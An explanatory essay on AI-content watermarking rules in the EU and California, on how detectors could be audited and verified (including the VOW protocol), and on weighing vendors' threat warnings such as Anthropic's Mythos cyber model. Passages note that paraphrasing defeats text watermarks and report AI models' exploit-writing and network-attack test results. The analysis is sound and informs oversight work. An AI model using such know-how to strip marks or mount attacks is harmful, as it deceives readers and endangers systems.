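A company is a provider if it develops a system, or has one developed, and offers it in the EU under its own name, whether or not the service is free and wherever the company is based. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a company that modifies someone else's generator and offers the result under its own brand also becomes a provider, so it can't leave the marking to the original developer. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means, but they will still shape what supervisors expect, according to William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines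 published*.

Nobody has to approve a watermark before launch. Each provider decides for itself whether its watermarks are reliable enough and how much more is "technically feasible", and it knows far more about what is feasible than the authority that might challenge it.

The details are in a voluntary code, which six independent experts drafted after consulting companies, researchers and civil society. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues) has one section for providers and one for organisations that publish AI content. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have assessed it as adequate. By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed, 103 of them for the providers' section (European Commission, 2026).

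Signing the EU's code of practice makes it easier for a company to deal with the authorities. In its question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the European Commission promises that enforcement will focus on whether signatories follow the code. But signing isn't conclusive evidence that a company obeys the law, and companies that haven't signed have the same legal duty.

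Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have all signed the providers' section. In August, Indicator and WITNESS looked for public detectors from thirteen providers. Seven of those providers were missing from the November list of signatories: Adobe, ElevenLabs, HeyGen, Midjourney, Suno, TikTok and the maker of Grok. Some of the seven may comply in other ways, but outsiders can't hold them to a common set of promises.

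### What signatories promise

Signatories generally put both signed metadata and an invisible watermark on images, audio, video and documents. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark.

Signatories must also supply a free detector for their own marks. It can be software, an online service or a public specification that lets others build one. A signatory with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who send very large numbers of requests if the service is costly to run. But every signatory must give regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and civil society groups free access with no limit on volume.

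This last promise could remove one of the main obstacles to independent testing, the ban on bulk queries at public checkers such as Google's. Under the code, Google has to offer researchers in the EU another form of access. But the code also encourages rate limits as a defence against attackers, and a cautious company could apply them to researchers too. Laboratories outside the EU may have no right to this access.

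Some of the less conspicuous promises are useful to testers as well:

- Anyone can ask for a signed copy of a detector's result, with the time and a hash of the file. If the same file later gets a different verdict, the tester can prove it.
- The company must delete submitted content immediately after the check and can't use it for other purposes, apart from a few such as security and feedback that users have agreed to. This makes it harder to train a detector on a tester's samples.
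- A company that replaces a detector must make sure that the new one works at least as well and can still read the old marks.

The rules for plain text are looser. Signatories may restrict their text detectors to verified experts with a legitimate need, such as schools, journalists and researchers, on the grounds that these detectors are less reliable and could mislead the public. The restriction is meant to last until more reliable detectors become the state of the art, but Bontcheva and colleagues set no end date.

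This gives vendors an incentive to leave text detection unreliable. A company that would lose users if everyone could check its text can keep its detector closed to the public while detection is unreliable, and such companies do much of the research that could improve it. An outside body could weaken this incentive by deciding when text detectors are good enough to open to the public.

The code also bans signatories from selling, supplying or promoting tools whose purpose is to get round the marks. This may not stop a signatory from selling a humanizer alongside a detector, because it can say that the humanizer's purpose is to improve style or to protect writers from post-hoc detectors, which don't look for marks. Neither QuillBot nor Undetectable AI was on the November list, so the ban doesn't bind them.

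### Testing without a pass mark

Signatories must test their marks and detectors under realistic conditions before launch and regularly afterwards. They must measure error rates on varied material, including content from other sources, and as far as possible on data they didn't use in development. They must also test against ordinary changes, such as cropping, screenshots, paraphrasing and translation into another language and back, and against deliberate attacks.

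This is a better test plan than most vendors publish, and by the FTC's account Workado would not have met it. But the code requires "low" error rates without setting a maximum. A signatory whose detector finds 42% of marked text in one language could call that the state of the art, and an authority would have no threshold to cite against it.

Even the term "error rate" is unclear. The glossary defines it as the probability of wrongly classifying content as AI-generated, which covers only false positives. By that definition, a detector that never flags anything has an error rate of zero. The main text also includes the question of how accurately the detector finds the mark in unaltered content, so a fair reading counts misses too. A company that wants to look good could still quote only the false-positive rate.

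Until recognised benchmarks exist, signatories test against their own benchmarks and good industry practice. They may bring in independent experts but don't have to. They must "report" the results, but the code doesn't explicitly require publication.

National market surveillance authorities have more access. If they make a reasoned request, signatories must give them the documents describing how they comply and access to the marking and detection systems. These documents can be fairly general, since the code requires only a high-level description. The authorities have stronger legal powers under the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, which allows them to demand technical data, inspect premises without warning, obtain products under a false identity and reverse-engineer them.

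The last two powers would have helped the regulators in the Volkswagen case. An authority could open ordinary accounts at several AI companies, generate a few thousand texts and images, and test whether the companies' detectors identify them. The law already allows this, but there is no standard for how many a detector may miss.

### California's version

California's AI Transparency Act took effect at the same time as the European rules. It requires companies to put hidden disclosures in the images, video and audio their systems generate, stating the provider, the system and the time of creation. Companies must also give the public a free tool for reading these disclosures.

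The Act doesn't cover text, so a company can comply with it without marking the essays its chatbot writes. The May 2024 draft would have required a public detector for text and a visible notice on it (California Legislature, *California AI Transparency Act*, 2024). Senator Josh Becker's office quotes the chairs of the European working group on marking, who call the California and European rules aligned (*California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*, 2026). That is broadly true for pictures and sound, but the rules differ completely for text, which fits OpenAI's decision to watermark ChatGPT's text by default only in the EU.

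At first the Act applied only to systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users, but lawmakers changed that within two months. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the amendment, SB 1000, took effect on 30 September and extended the Act to any generator publicly accessible in California, however small. The amendment exempts systems designed mainly as assistive technology until 2029.

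SB 1000 also replaced the "AI detection tool" with a "disclosure verification tool". The new name is more accurate, because a tool that reads a company's own marks can't tell whether an unmarked picture is real. Companies may now use another firm's tool and may limit access to prevent misuse. They must still ask users how well the tool works and act on relevant feedback, but neither Morrison Foerster nor Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) mentions a maximum error rate for the tool or a test companies must run first.

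Another provision gives providers a reason not to monitor their licensees. A provider that knows a licensee has altered its system so that the system no longer complies with the Act has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee. But it has no duty to check for such changes, so a provider that never checks will seldom have to act.

Private citizens can't sue under the Act, so enforcement is up to the state's attorney general and other public lawyers. Large online platforms may give them unplanned help from January 2027, when the platforms will have to look for provenance data in what users post. A platform that receives thousands of pictures from a generator will be able to see whether they carry the generator's marks.

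### What a breach could cost

The EU's maximum fine is the higher of €15 million or 3% of turnover for large companies but, as Jarovsky points out, the lower of the two for small and medium-sized ones. California's penalty was $5,000 per violation when the Act took effect. Each day counts as a separate violation, so a violation lasting a year would cost about $1.8 million.

| Company | Yearly revenue | EU maximum | One violation in California for a year |
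|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Google's parent | About $400 billion | $12 billion | $1.8 million |
| OpenAI | About $13 billion | $390 million | $1.8 million |
| A small start-up | $5 million | $150,000 | $1.8 million |

(The first two revenue figures are approximate totals for 2025, and the start-up is invented.)

A $1.8 million penalty is less than three minutes of Alphabet's revenue but more than a third of the start-up's yearly revenue. Since September, the Act has applied to start-ups too. A flat daily penalty is hardest on the companies whose output reaches the fewest people. California could collect much more from a large company if a court counted every unmarked picture as a violation, but the rule about days suggests a lower count. The state can also ask a court to order compliance, which might matter more to Alphabet than the money.

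The European maximum is large even compared with the $4.3 billion that Volkswagen paid in American penalties, which was about 2% of its 2016 revenue. But authorities can fine less than the maximum, and they must consider how serious a breach was and how long it lasted. It would be awkward to punish a weak watermark heavily when the law requires only what is feasible.

The Act also has a separate fine for giving an authority incorrect or misleading information in answer to a request. For large companies this can reach €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, whichever is higher, which is less than the maximum fine for having a bad detector. A company with poor test results might therefore be tempted to conceal them, unless it expects to receive both fines if an authority finds out. Volkswagen's experience suggests that lying should carry the higher fine, because a system that relies on companies' own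 declarations depends on their telling the truth.

### The case for flexible rules

Bontcheva and colleagues explain that the code leaves so much open because no single marking technique meets all four legal requirements and the techniques are changing quickly. Apart from signed metadata, they had no common standards to refer to when they finished the code. A fixed requirement could have committed companies to a method that attackers would soon defeat, or kept out a better one. The code therefore lets a company use a different technique if it can prove the results are at least as good. The drafters were also concerned about the burden on small companies. Roughly half of the early signatories were small or recent firms.

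These are good arguments against prescribing a technique, but weaker ones against requiring companies to publish their results. A company could switch to a new watermark every month and still report how much of its output the detector found, at what false-positive rate and for which languages. Publishing results would also help researchers develop the missing benchmark, since they could see which measurements were comparable. The drafters could reply that forgers would learn from detailed results where a watermark is weakest. That may justify withholding some results, but hardly the basic error rates, which OpenAI has published for its text watermark without obvious harm.

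Other critics doubt that marking can work well under any rules. In *The EU is forcing tech companies to label deepfakes. Will it work?*, Bertuzzi (2026) points out that companies' marking methods don't always work together, that editing and sharing can destroy marks, and that a deepfake made outside Europe can reach millions of Europeans within minutes. The first problem is the easiest to fix. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together, for instance through a shared detector or a public "signpost" in each item that shows which detector to use.

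The choice between these two methods affects the number of false accusations. Suppose 100 companies each have a detector with a false-positive rate of one in 10,000, and a shared service runs all of them on every picture. If their errors are independent, the service will wrongly flag about 1% of pictures, a hundred times the rate of any one detector. With a signpost, the service needs to run only one detector and avoids most of this increase. But removing the signpost could keep the service from running the right detector.

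PetaPixel's *EU to Require Labels on Realistic AI Images From Sunday* (2026) quotes Meta's warning that a growing number of labels could end up "overwhelming people" and complicate regulation for providers. Meta would benefit from lighter rules, but its concern about labels is reasonable. It applies more to the visible labels that publishers must put on deepfakes than to hidden marks, which people see only if they look for them.

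UniSC's *New EU laws make AI content labels compulsory*, an article from an Australian university, asks whether labelling could backfire. Research in a related field provides some evidence that it could. In experiments that Gordon Pennycook and his co-authors published in 2020, putting warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe the false headlines without warnings. If the same thing happens with AI labels, a system that marks most AI pictures could make the unmarked ones more convincing. People who want to deceive are also the most likely to remove a mark. Error rates therefore matter more, because the public can't know how much the absence of a mark proves unless somebody publishes how often marks go missing.

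### Since 2 December

The grace period for older systems ended on 2 December 2026. As of 5 December, there was no public report of a fine or a formal investigation under Article 50(2), or of a benchmark endorsed by the Commission's AI Office. Three days is too short for the absence of fines to mean much. Newer systems have been subject to the rule for four months, but a careful investigation could easily take longer.

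The missing benchmark matters more, because until one exists the companies' internal tests are the main evidence of compliance. The Commission planned to launch two task forces of signatories in September, with work that includes improving marking methods and sharing good practice. The AI Office is supposed to consult the task force on marking before it endorses a benchmark. Consulting companies makes sense because they know a great deal about testing watermarks, but they would also be helping to write the test that their own products must pass. Vendors had the same conflict of interest when they outnumbered testers in the antivirus industry's standards body. California has taken a first step towards outside checking with two laws on who may audit AI companies' compliance, though Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that auditors won't have to register until 2029.

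## Deciding what the checker must be allowed to see

An independent auditor still needs enough access to test a vendor's claims. An auditor can check some claims about a watermark with only a working detector, but others require outputs, settings or keys that vendors normally keep private. For each claim, a regulator or buyer can work out the least access needed to settle it.

### Five levels of access

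| What the checker gets | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no detector | Both error rates at the vendor's threshold | Error rates at any other threshold |
| A detector that reports a score | How misses trade off against false flags | Whether the mark makes the output worse |
| Matched outputs with and without the mark | Effect on quality, and whether readers notice | Whether customers get the same version |
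| The deployed settings | Which output the vendor leaves unmarked on purpose | Whether the mark can identify users |
| How the vendor assigns and stores keys | Whether the mark can identify users | What the vendor records by other means |

Seeing a detector's scores helps a tester most when errors are rare. Suppose a vendor assumes that the scores of unmarked texts have a standard deviation of 1, and calculates that its detector flags one human-written text in 10,000. If repeated phrases raise the true standard deviation to 1.2, the detector will flag about one in 1,000. A tester with 1,000 human texts and only yes-or-no results would expect about one false flag, and could easily see none. With the scores, the same tester could measure the standard deviation to within about 5%, and the mistake would be obvious. Nemecek and colleagues point out that existing detectors already compute a score,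 which the public interface then reduces to a verdict. The vendor can therefore choose whether to report it.

Customers can't turn Claude's watermark off, so only Anthropic can produce matched outputs with and without it. The checker should choose the prompts, because a vendor could pick ones on which the watermark does no harm. It should also ask for several answers to each prompt, to see whether the watermark makes them more alike. The vendor might still prepare a special sample, as Qihoo did for the antivirus laboratories. To catch this, the checker can buy answers to the same prompts through an ordinary account and see whether the detector finds the mark equally often in both sets.

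The deployed settings include the watermark's version and strength, the number of earlier tokens that go into the seed, and any cutoff below which the software leaves predictable words unmarked. They can make a big difference. In the earlier example of scattered edits, making the seed from one earlier token instead of four would leave 81% of the evidence intact instead of 59%. Vendors may worry that publishing the settings would help people remove the mark. Nemecek and colleagues reply that the settings reveal nothing about the key and that effective removal methods don't depend on them.

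### What only a key audit can settle

No detector or sample of text can confirm Anthropic's assurance that its watermark can't identify users because, as described earlier, a company could trace texts by giving each customer a different key. Researchers have also designed watermarks that carry a short message, such as an account number. The published version of SynthID-Text carries no message, but Nemecek and colleagues stress that this is a design choice, not a technical limit.

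Tracing by key would require longer texts as the number of keys tried grew, which makes some fears more plausible than others. If a company had a million customers and tried all their keys on a text, it would have a million chances of a false match. To keep the overall risk of a false match at 1%, each key's false-positive rate could be no higher than one in 100 million. By the formula for *z*, the text would then have to be about six times as long as for a single key at the 1% level. This would make it hard to trace short posts by unknown authors. But an investigator who already suspected ten customers would need a text less than twice as long as for a single key.

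An auditor could settle the question by looking inside the company:

1. Count the watermarking keys and find out who can use them.
2. Read the software that chooses a key for each request, and check whether it takes the customer's account into account.
3. Generate texts from several unrelated accounts and confirm that the same key reads them all.
4. Check how often the company replaces its keys, and what it does with the old ones.
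5. Come back without warning, since one visit shows only how the system worked that day.

A clean result would confirm what Anthropic says about the watermark, but it wouldn't prove that nobody can trace a text. A company can also trace a text without a watermark, by searching its logs for a match. The EU's code of practice, by Bontcheva and colleagues, allows such logging as an optional extra, but requires signatories that use it to show users the logging policy and give them control over what the company records. An audit meant to answer fears of surveillance should cover the logs as well as the keys.

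### Five requirements and who could meet them

Nemecek and colleagues turn the missing evidence into five requirements:

| Requirement | Who could meet it |
|---|---|
| Release matched outputs and a detector that reports scores, with the thresholds | Each vendor |
| Disclose the deployed settings, including any cutoff and how much output falls below it | Each vendor |
| Open the keys and the detector to audit | An accredited auditor, if the vendor lets it in |
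| Agree on a common test | A standards body or the European Commission |
| Provide a common way to query every vendor's detector | The signatories of the EU code, acting together |

A vendor could meet the first two on its own, and Nemecek and colleagues think this would take few resources. No vendor had released matched outputs when they wrote in September 2026. They take this as a sign that the companies have decided not to release them, though a company that had launched its watermark only weeks earlier could fairly ask for more time.

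Besides keys, Nemecek and colleagues want the audit requirement to cover publishing detectors' error rates and providing a way to dispute a result without relying on the vendor alone. At present, a writer whose text is wrongly attributed to Claude can challenge the finding only through Anthropic's own detector.

A common test is needed because existing benchmarks use different text lengths, edits and false-positive rates, so the same watermark could pass one and fail another. NIST, the US standards agency, has published guidance on evaluating watermarks, but it isn't specific enough to run as a test. The AI Act lets the Commission impose common rules if it finds the code of practice inadequate, but that seems unlikely for now because the Commission has already assessed the code as adequate.

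The common way to query detectors is the closest to being put into practice. Signatories to the code must make their watermark detectors work together by February 2027, so Nemecek and colleagues are a little unfair when they complain that the code doesn't specify a common query method. Besides the shared detector and the signpost mentioned earlier, Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) lists two ways to comply: a standard interface that sends each query to the right detector, or any other arrangement that works about as well.

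However, Freshfields mentions no duty to return a score or state an error rate, and Nemecek and colleagues want both. A shared service that returned only a yes or a no would save a newspaper time, but the newspaper would not know how far to trust the answer.

### What Anthropic and Google allow today

The eligible groups listed earlier must apply for access to Claude's text detector through Anthropic's online form. Anthropic says it plans to expand access over time. Stellman (2026) noted on 20 November, in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, that most people still couldn't test a text for the watermark.

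Anthropic warns that a detected mark is "not fully conclusive", but neither its help page nor its August post gives a true-positive rate, a false-positive rate or a threshold. They also don't explain whether the detector reports a score or whether researchers may publish their findings. A researcher should settle permission to publish before starting, and a school with access would have to measure the error rates itself before relying on a flag.

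Google has opened its detector to more people, but for fewer kinds of content. *SynthID Detector*, Google's 2025 announcement of the checking site, said the site accepted text as well as images, audio and video, and would highlight the parts most likely to carry the watermark. Journalists, media professionals and researchers could join a waiting list. Google DeepMind's *SynthID Detector onboarding form*, from the period of limited access, describes a site for images, audio and video. Applicants had to be working journalists or verification professionals with a work email address, so most academic researchers would not have qualified.

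The site is now open to everyone, and Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists the Gemini chatbot, Google Search and the Chrome browser as other places to check images, video and audio. It doesn't list text, so a teacher has no public way to ask Google about a student's essay.

Google and its co-authors published detection results for SynthID-Text in 2024. But Nemecek and colleagues found that, as of September 2026, no company had disclosed how it calibrated its deployed text detector or reported that detector's error rates across a large population of texts. OpenAI has since published some detection rates for its own text watermark.

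### Openness against security

Some of the restrictions are reasonable, because a detector open to everyone can also help people defeat or fake the mark. Bontcheva and colleagues accept this and require signatories to protect access to their detectors where uncontrolled use could weaken the marking.

Open access to a detector can also harm privacy. Huang, Raffel and colleagues (2026), in *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models*, point out that anyone with an unrestricted detector could scan a person's public posts and learn which subjects they rely on AI for. A compliance team permitted to check a company's published reports could use the same tool on employees' private drafts.

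Huang and colleagues propose detection keys that work only on certain content. The vendor's software labels each output, for example by subject, and each key can read only marks with particular labels. At a scientific conference, the organiser responsible for biology papers would get a biology key, which would reveal nothing about marks on physics papers. If somebody stole that key, the damage would be limited to biology.

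This depends on software that labels outputs consistently, even after small edits. It also doesn't stop the biology organiser from misusing the key on biology papers. And it restricts the people who receive keys but not the vendor, which still holds the master key and decides who gets the others.

A simpler compromise is to give accredited testers scores and bulk access, while everyone else gets a yes-or-no check with a daily limit. The public would then have to trust the testers, so it would matter who appoints and pays them. Under the EU code, a signatory that stops providing its own detector without a replacement, for example because it is closing down, must already make the detector available to the authorities in confidence. If authorities can keep a detector safe after a company has closed, they should be able to do so while the company is still in business.

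### Checking an answer without trusting the vendor

Under any of these arrangements, the checker still has to trust the vendor's answer. A vendor could deny that an embarrassing text carries its mark, and nobody without the key could prove otherwise. The checker must also send the text to the vendor, which a hospital or law firm may not be free to do.

Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VOW*, use cryptography to deal with both problems. Their watermark is simpler than SynthID-Text. The secret key and the two previous tokens determine whether each possible next token is "green" or "red", with equal chances, and the model favours green ones. Unmarked text should be about half green, while marked text has more. A check works like this:

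1. Before using the watermark, the vendor publishes a signed record. It contains a public key that commits the vendor to its secret key without revealing it, the exact statistical test, and a list of the outputs the vendor promises to mark.
2. The checker splits the text into overlapping groups of three tokens, drops any repeats, and turns each group into a number. It disguises each number with a random value of its own and sends the results to the vendor.
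3. The vendor applies its secret key to the disguised numbers and returns the answers, with a proof that it used the key it had committed to.
4. The checker verifies the proof, and stops if it fails.
5. The checker removes the disguise and learns whether each group is green or red. It counts the greens and computes the verdict using the published test.

A small example of the disguise uses arithmetic in which only the remainder after dividing by 23 counts. Say the checker's number is 3, its random value is 4 and the vendor's secret key is 5. The checker sends 3⁴, which is 81 and leaves a remainder of 12. The vendor raises 12 to the power of 5 and returns the remainder, 18. The checker then removes its disguise by raising 18 to the power of 3, which leaves 13, the same remainder as 3⁵. This works because raising 3 to the power of 4 and then to the power of 3 gives 3 again. The checker now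 has its result, and neither side has seen the other's number. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody could find the secrets by trial and error.

Luan and colleagues set the test to flag one unmarked text in 100,000. At that setting, a text with 200 different groups needs at least 131 green ones to be flagged. A dishonest vendor can refuse to answer, but it has practically no chance of producing a false answer that passes the proof check. The vendor learns how many groups the text has, and may learn who is asking and when, but it doesn't learn the words.

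The checker can also keep a record of the exchange. A court or university appeals panel that had the text could later use this record to repeat the calculation without the vendor's help or secret key. This would go some way towards the independent route for disputes that Nemecek and colleagues want. A student could show a panel exactly what the vendor's key revealed about an essay, without asking the panel to trust the vendor.

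### How well VOW works

Luan and colleagues tested VOW on text from Qwen2.5-3B, a small model that anyone can download. VOW detected 93.6% of marked texts with 100 tokens and 99.4% of those with 200. It wrongly flagged six of a million unmarked texts, when about ten were expected at that setting. With so few errors, the difference could easily be chance. The calculation took about 0.06 seconds for a 500-token text, but the checker and vendor had to exchange about 13.5 times as much data as the text contained.

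Such figures need testing. In the same experiment, another watermark at the same setting wrongly flagged 136 of the million texts, more than 13 times as many as its calculated rate implied.

VOW's 99.4% is far higher than the 39% that Nemecek and colleagues measured for SynthID-Text at 200 tokens, even though VOW used a much stricter threshold. The cryptography isn't the reason, since two ordinary watermarks did about as well as VOW. All three make the model favour green tokens, while the version of SynthID-Text in that test leaves the probabilities unchanged. At its default strength, VOW raises each green token's probability relative to the red ones about 20-fold.

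This affects quality:

| Measure | No watermark | VOW, weaker setting | VOW, default setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked texts detected | – | 98.7% | 99.4% |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 5.10 | 6.23 | 6.71 |
| Maths problems solved | 81.1% | 78.5% | 78.0% |
| Working programs | 54.9% | 53.7% | 50.0% |

The differences in the last row come from a small set of problems, so they are imprecise. Still, a vendor that has promised its customers no practical loss of quality would struggle to adopt VOW in this form. The weaker setting looks like a better choice, since it misses only slightly more texts and damages code less.

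### What VOW can't show

VOW proves that the vendor answered honestly about the text in a query, but not that the vendor marks everything it has promised to mark. A company could leave the watermark out of its most popular product and still answer every query truthfully.

To find out whether the vendor marks all its output, somebody has to sample it. A tester could buy 1,000 texts of 200 tokens each through ordinary accounts and check them all for the mark. At the detection rate Luan and colleagues report, about six would go undetected if the vendor had marked every one. If 60 did, either the texts were harder to mark than those in the experiment or the vendor had left some unmarked. The tester would need to rule out the first explanation before accusing the vendor.

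After another language model had paraphrased the marked texts, VOW detected fewer than 10% of them, even with a looser threshold that would flag one unmarked text in 100. None of the other watermarks in the experiment remained reliable either. A negative result therefore means little for a text that somebody may have rewritten.

A positive result is reliable only if the vendor has used the key just where it said it would and nobody has faked the mark. VOW makes misuse of the detector harder to spot, because the vendor can't see what people are checking. The checker can also mislead others by testing only a convenient excerpt, so an organisation should decide which documents to check, and in what form, before it sees any results.

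VOW could narrow the dispute over whether watermarks identify users. If texts from a hundred unrelated accounts all carried the mark of the one key in the published record, the vendor couldn't have used only a separate key for each account. But the vendor might have added a second, secret watermark, so a sceptical customer would still want an audit of the keys.

Anthropic and Google also cannot use VOW as it is, because it works with watermarks that sort tokens into green and red. SynthID-Text's tournament would need a different protocol.

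### Watermarks that anyone can check

Publicly detectable watermarks let people check text without the vendor's involvement. The vendor uses a secret key to embed a digital signature in the text, and anyone with the matching public key can detect it. Publishing the public key doesn't let people forge the mark, because that key can only verify signatures.

The drawback is that the text must be long, because the whole signature has to be encoded in the choice of words. The scheme that Luan and colleagues tested needed about 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 English words.

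| | Vendor's own detector | VOW | Publicly detectable watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the vendor see the text? | Yes | No | No |
| Can the checker verify the answer? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can the vendor refuse to answer? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Marked texts detected | Varies | 99.4% at 200 tokens | 97.4% at 1,000 tokens |

Replacing some of the words with synonyms also destroyed the signature. Embedding it made the writing much worse. Perplexity rose from about 5 to 1,885, and the model solved none of the programming problems. Luan and colleagues tested this rival to their own method on a single small model, so a better version may do less damage. But even a better version would need text long enough to hold the signature. Under the EU code, companies are expected to watermark text longer than 200 tokens, so a company that relied on this scheme alone would leave most emails and short answers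 without a mark that anyone could read.

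## Judging a warning from the firm that sells the defence

Vendors of watermarks and detectors mostly make reassuring claims, but a firm that sells protection can also gain by saying that a threat is serious. Such a warning is hard to check afterwards, even with full access to the product, because people who believe it take precautions that change what happens.

### The Michelangelo virus

Michelangelo was a computer virus that spread on floppy disks and overwrote data on infected PCs on 6 March, the artist's birthday. An Australian researcher found it in 1991. A scare began in January 1992, after news agencies reported that a computer maker had shipped up to 500 infected machines.

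In February Reuters reported an estimate by John McAfee, whose company sold antivirus software, that the virus was on five million computers worldwide. A manager at one of his competitors soon gave the same figure. According to Smith's *The Little Virus That Didn't*, McAfee based his estimate on a study that had found the virus on 15% of the computers at 600 sites. McAfee later said he had told reporters "50,000 to 5 million, take your pick", a range so wide that almost no outcome could have proved it wrong.

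On the day, reporters found only a few thousand damaged computers. *Michelangelo fiasco* (Rosenberger, 1992) records that AT&T lost data on two of its roughly 250,000 PCs. McAfee lowered his estimate to 10,000 by assuming that the victims who phoned him, about 500 people, were 5% of the total.

McAfee said that the low number was partly due to the precautions people had taken. He had a point, since shops were selling out of antivirus programs and more than 250,000 people had obtained a free removal tool from Symantec. But to turn five million cases into 10,000, users would have had to protect 99.8% of the infected machines. If 15% of AT&T's PCs had been infected, the company would have had to deal with about 37,500 of them and miss only two. (The damage does understate the number of infections somewhat. Graham Cluley's *Memories of the Michelangelo virus* mentions a bug that stopped the virus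 from triggering on many older PCs.)

The forecast would have been easier to check before 6 March than after it. One expert put the infection rate in the United States at 25%. A survey of 1,000 randomly chosen American PCs in February would have found about 250 infections if that estimate was right, and about one if the true rate was one in 1,000.

McAfee had an obvious interest in the scare, and his company raised $42 million by selling shares that October. He denied seeking publicity and said that calls from people who hadn't paid for his software cost him money. But Alan Solomon and Peter Tippett, who also sold antivirus software, thought the threat was exaggerated. The 25% figure came from a professor at Hamburg University, where a research centre gave away its removal tool. Anyone who discounted the vendors' forecasts and trusted the academic's would have been less accurate.

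### What Anthropic said about Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company said Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws that developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It warned that such abilities would soon spread and that the consequences "could be severe".

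Eleven other organisations joined Project Glasswing at its launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 others that maintain important software also received access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in model credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, the model would cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. That was about five times the price of Anthropic's Opus models, judging by the comparison in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

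The $100 million in credits cost Anthropic less than the same amount in cash, because they pay for its own product, and they introduced large companies to a model those companies might keep paying for. The announcement also brought Anthropic a lot of attention. In *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called it "very much a PR play", although he thought the underlying danger was real. Some of the partners have similar interests, since CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Microsoft all sell protection against attacks.

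Unlike McAfee, however, Anthropic gave up revenue by keeping its best model off general sale. It is unclear how much revenue it gave up, because it may not have had enough computing power to serve everyone. When it released a similar model in June, it planned to remove the model from ordinary subscriptions after two weeks until it had more capacity.

Schneier and David Lie write in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber within days of the Mythos announcement and also kept it from the general public. Axios describes OpenAI's system for distributing its cyber-capable models as similar to Anthropic's. OpenAI's warning does little to corroborate Anthropic's, because both companies sell such models and benefit from the same publicity. Schneier suspected that OpenAI just wanted some of the attention.

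### The British government's test

The AI Security Institute, part of the British government, ran its own tests of Mythos. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

A harder test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company's network in 32 steps. The institute estimates it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. With only ten attempts, Mythos's true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

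Mythos failed to finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network that leads to them, so the result doesn't show how well it would attack the industrial equipment.

Both simulations were easier than many real networks because they had no defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the model. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside, but couldn't tell whether it could break into well-defended ones. This confirms a substantial part of Anthropic's warning, but doesn't show that a general release would have had severe consequences.

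*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos, which the institute tested in May, finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three. It also outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that both companies' models had substantially exceeded the institute's forecast, in which AI hacking ability doubled every 4.7 months. Anthropic was still ahead five weeks after its announcement, but it was no longer the only company with a model this far above the forecast.

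### Finding the same flaws with small models

AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding software flaws, questioned whether finding them requires a model like Mythos. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes how the company cut out the code relevant to flaws that Anthropic had publicised and showed it to eight small, cheap models. All eight, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens, noticed a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Only one fully explained a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD.

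Finding a flaw in a short extract is much easier than finding it in a whole operating system. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the sceptics' arguments, objects that AISLE told the models where to look and gave them hints. Fort acknowledges that the experiment didn't test whether small models could find the flaws on their own, but argues that good software around a model can narrow down where it has to look.

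A reader then pointed out that one of the small models still reported a flaw in the code after FreeBSD had repaired it. Fort tested six models on both versions, three times each. All six detected the flaw in the original every time, but only one consistently classified the repaired code as safe, and three flagged it as dangerous every time.

This makes the score of eight out of eight much less impressive, because a model that flags everything would get the same score. Most code in a program is sound, so that model's real findings would be hard to pick out among its false alarms.

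AISLE's work on real software is better evidence. Fort says its full system, using models from several companies, has found more than 180 flaws that outsiders confirmed, in over 30 projects. This gives good reason to doubt that finding serious flaws requires Mythos, though it doesn't show that small models are enough. AISLE also sells the surrounding system, so it has a commercial reason to say that the system matters more than the model.

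The comparison leaves out much of what worried Anthropic. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), the company's researchers say they were most concerned about Mythos's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. Schneier and Lie cite Anthropic's result that Mythos produced 181 working attacks from a set of Firefox flaws, while the company's previous flagship model produced two. AISLE's small models suggested plausible ways to attack FreeBSD, but Fort didn't test whether those attacks worked.

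### What happened to the reported flaws

The people who maintain a program are usually well placed to judge a report of a flaw in it, and a false report wastes their time. According to Anthropic's May 2026 update, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier.

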